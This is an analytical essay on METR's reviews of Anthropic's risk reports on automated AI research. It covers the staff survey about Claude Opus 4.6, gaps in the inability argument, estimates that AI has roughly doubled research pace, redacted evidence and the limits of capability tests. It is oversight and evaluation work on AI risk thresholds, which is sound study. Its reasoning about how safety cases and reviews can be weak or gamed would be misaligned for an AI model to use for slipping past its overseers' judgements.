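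METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But people may be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. Following up only the high answers could also move the result in only one direction, because nobody would have found out if one of the other 11 had misread the question and chosen the lowest answer.

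One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", counted the missing answer as a no, and reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR thought an accurate summary would have been that one person had not answered directly and that the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

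A reader of the *Risk Report* could not have discovered this. The model's system card, which Anthropic published at release to describe the model's capabilities and testing, mentions the five higher answers, but METR learned about the missing one only through correspondence.

METR also thought the survey's wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. The title referred to "ASL 4", a higher safety level in Anthropic's policy, and the opening told staff that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems and the small sample minor.

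A more serious problem was that staff might not be able to judge this at all. METR had run a randomised trial of how AI affects software developers' productivity, which made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that staff could predict what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

The staff's comments may be better evidence than the count of their answers. Staff wrote that Opus 4.6 could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities. Both weaknesses could be tested directly.

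### The two missing links

Anthropic needed to connect AI research with every other field in which automation could be dangerous, but the *Risk Report* does so only with the words "early proxy". METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. Evidence could come from comparisons between models and human experts in several fields, from trials of how much models help researchers, or from experts who had tried to automate their own work. If the models were very weak in a field, simple test scores might be enough.

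METR did not investigate the assumption in depth because it lacked expertise in some of the fields, so its reason for thinking the proxy is probably right is not much clearer than Anthropic's.

The case also needed a claim that anything short of full automation is harmless. METR described how this could be false. Models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people only decided the overall direction of the research. This would not be full automation, but it could speed up progress enormously and lead to the same dangers.

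Written as side-claims in ordinary language, the missing links would be:

- If a model cannot automate AI research, it cannot automate research in any other dangerous field.
- If a model cannot fully automate research, it cannot speed research up enough to cause a catastrophe.

A reviewer might accept the statement about other fields given some evidence, but the statement about partial automation looks doubtful once it is written down.

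This gap is visible in the wording of Anthropic's own report. Its recommendations for the industry concern models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The argument about Opus 4.6 is about full automation, but the section concludes that the model does not meet the recommended threshold, which includes acceleration. A reader could have noticed the difference by comparing the two passages, without knowing anything about AI research.

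The report did include some information about acceleration. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic also thought, with low confidence, that its models had been improving at a fairly steady rate. It could have built an argument from this information, but would have had to explain how individual productivity affects the pace of research and why anyone should trust the estimates.

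METR's ratings reflect these gaps. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the overall risk was very low, but it was "uncertain" about the intermediate claim that this inability was enough to treat the risk as low.

### Why METR agreed anyway

METR reached its own conclusion using evidence from outside the *Risk Report*. It had estimated the length of software tasks that several Claude models could complete, and it had early results for Opus 4.6 from the MirrorCode evaluation. By the time of the review, people had also been using the model for months, and there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

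Treating an absence of reports as evidence can be an argument from ignorance. Here the absence carries some weight, because many people had access to the model and would have wanted to publicise such a success. It is weaker evidence about work that a company or government kept secret. Anthropic also could not have used months of public experience to justify releasing the model, because that experience came only after the release.

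In correspondence, Anthropic gave METR more information about how its staff used the model, the model's results on a combined index of capabilities, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this information meaningful but still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

METR reserved the rating "critical" for problems that would make it disagree with a report's key conclusion, and it rated no problem critical. But METR also had evidence from outside the report, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without it. In that case, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and treated some of the problems as critical if Anthropic could not supply it.

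METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. One assessed the *Risk Report* as it stood. The other took account of two changes that METR expected Anthropic to make:

- Anthropic would make clear that one participant had never directly answered the survey's main question.
- It would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that staff were asked to imagine. Without that word, the survey seemed to rule out more than it did.

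METR removed the corresponding criticisms from the updated version but recommended that people read the original. The revised report would describe the survey more accurately, but its argument would still not explain why AI research is a good proxy or why partial automation is safe.

Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. METR accepted this because the review process was still a pilot, and it wanted future agreements to let the company only remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing from this review. It had also allowed METR to announce that a review was under way, so readers could have asked what had happened if none appeared. Even so, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism, and readers cannot tell whether that happened.

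### From full automation to a doubled pace

Anthropic's next case also had to rule out acceleration of AI progress, because its threshold was broader. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on how the new model changed the analysis in the latest *Risk Report*. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of that card, a model now met the threshold if it could replace an entire set of researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace.

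Anthropic also distinguished a person's productivity from a field's rate of progress. Because of diminishing returns, it did not expect a fourfold increase in productivity to double that rate. The February case needed this kind of reasoning to use its productivity figures. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating because models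 had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives two reasons for the same rating. The model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The first reason is still an inability argument. The second is different because it assumes that the model speeds up research and depends on measuring by how much. It is also reassuring only if the current trend is safe.

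The measurement left very little margin. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August report with a private version that METR was allowed to read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

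Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than two" suggests that the company has not reached a threshold, while "roughly two" shows that a small error could reverse the answer. In Kelly's review procedure, that sensitivity to error would be a lack of robustness.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again supports the overall conclusion but not all of the argument. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

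On the same day, METR published a broader investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI.

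Whether this meets Anthropic's threshold depends partly on the wording. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July version of the company's policy has two conditions. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other resources. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

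The condition about causes is open to dispute. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. A strict reader could conclude that AI has not doubled the pace. A more cautious reader would reply that the policy requires only a plausible attribution, and that it is enough for AI to account for most of the increase.

Readers cannot settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is sensible, since faster AI development is the danger in question. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers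 at least know that some is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

### What a model still cannot do

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest tests of public models. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

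Models did worse when the task required judgement. Newsroom America describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results make an inability argument harder to write in the form that Goemans and colleagues proposed. They chose capture-the-flag exercises partly because a computer can mark them. But such tasks are also the easiest to train models on, so models tend to improve fastest on them. The tests that leading models still fail need human judges, who are slower and may disagree. An author who relies on those judges faces many of the problems in Anthropic's survey, including vague answers, small samples and pressure to reach a reassuring result.

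A developer would now find the cyber template itself difficult to complete for a leading model. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it has released. The template could still work for a much weaker model, because a very low score on an old test remains good evidence that the model cannot do the task.

Test results on public models also cannot show what an unreleased model is unable to do. Anthropic's risk reports cover models that it runs only internally, and an inability argument about one of these models needs results from that model.

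Even convincing evidence that models lack judgement would not show that automated research is safe. In METR's example, people keep control of the research direction, yet progress still becomes much faster. The author would also need to argue that human judgement slows the work enough to prevent this, but according to Mowshowitz, METR's investigation found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further.

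A developer who cannot support that claim has to argue from safeguards or from the model's behaviour. The February case contained little of either argument. Anthropic considered the model's limited capabilities sufficient and did not discuss its use and behaviour separately in that section. It did write that its risk reports would have to become more comprehensive if it became less confident in those limits.
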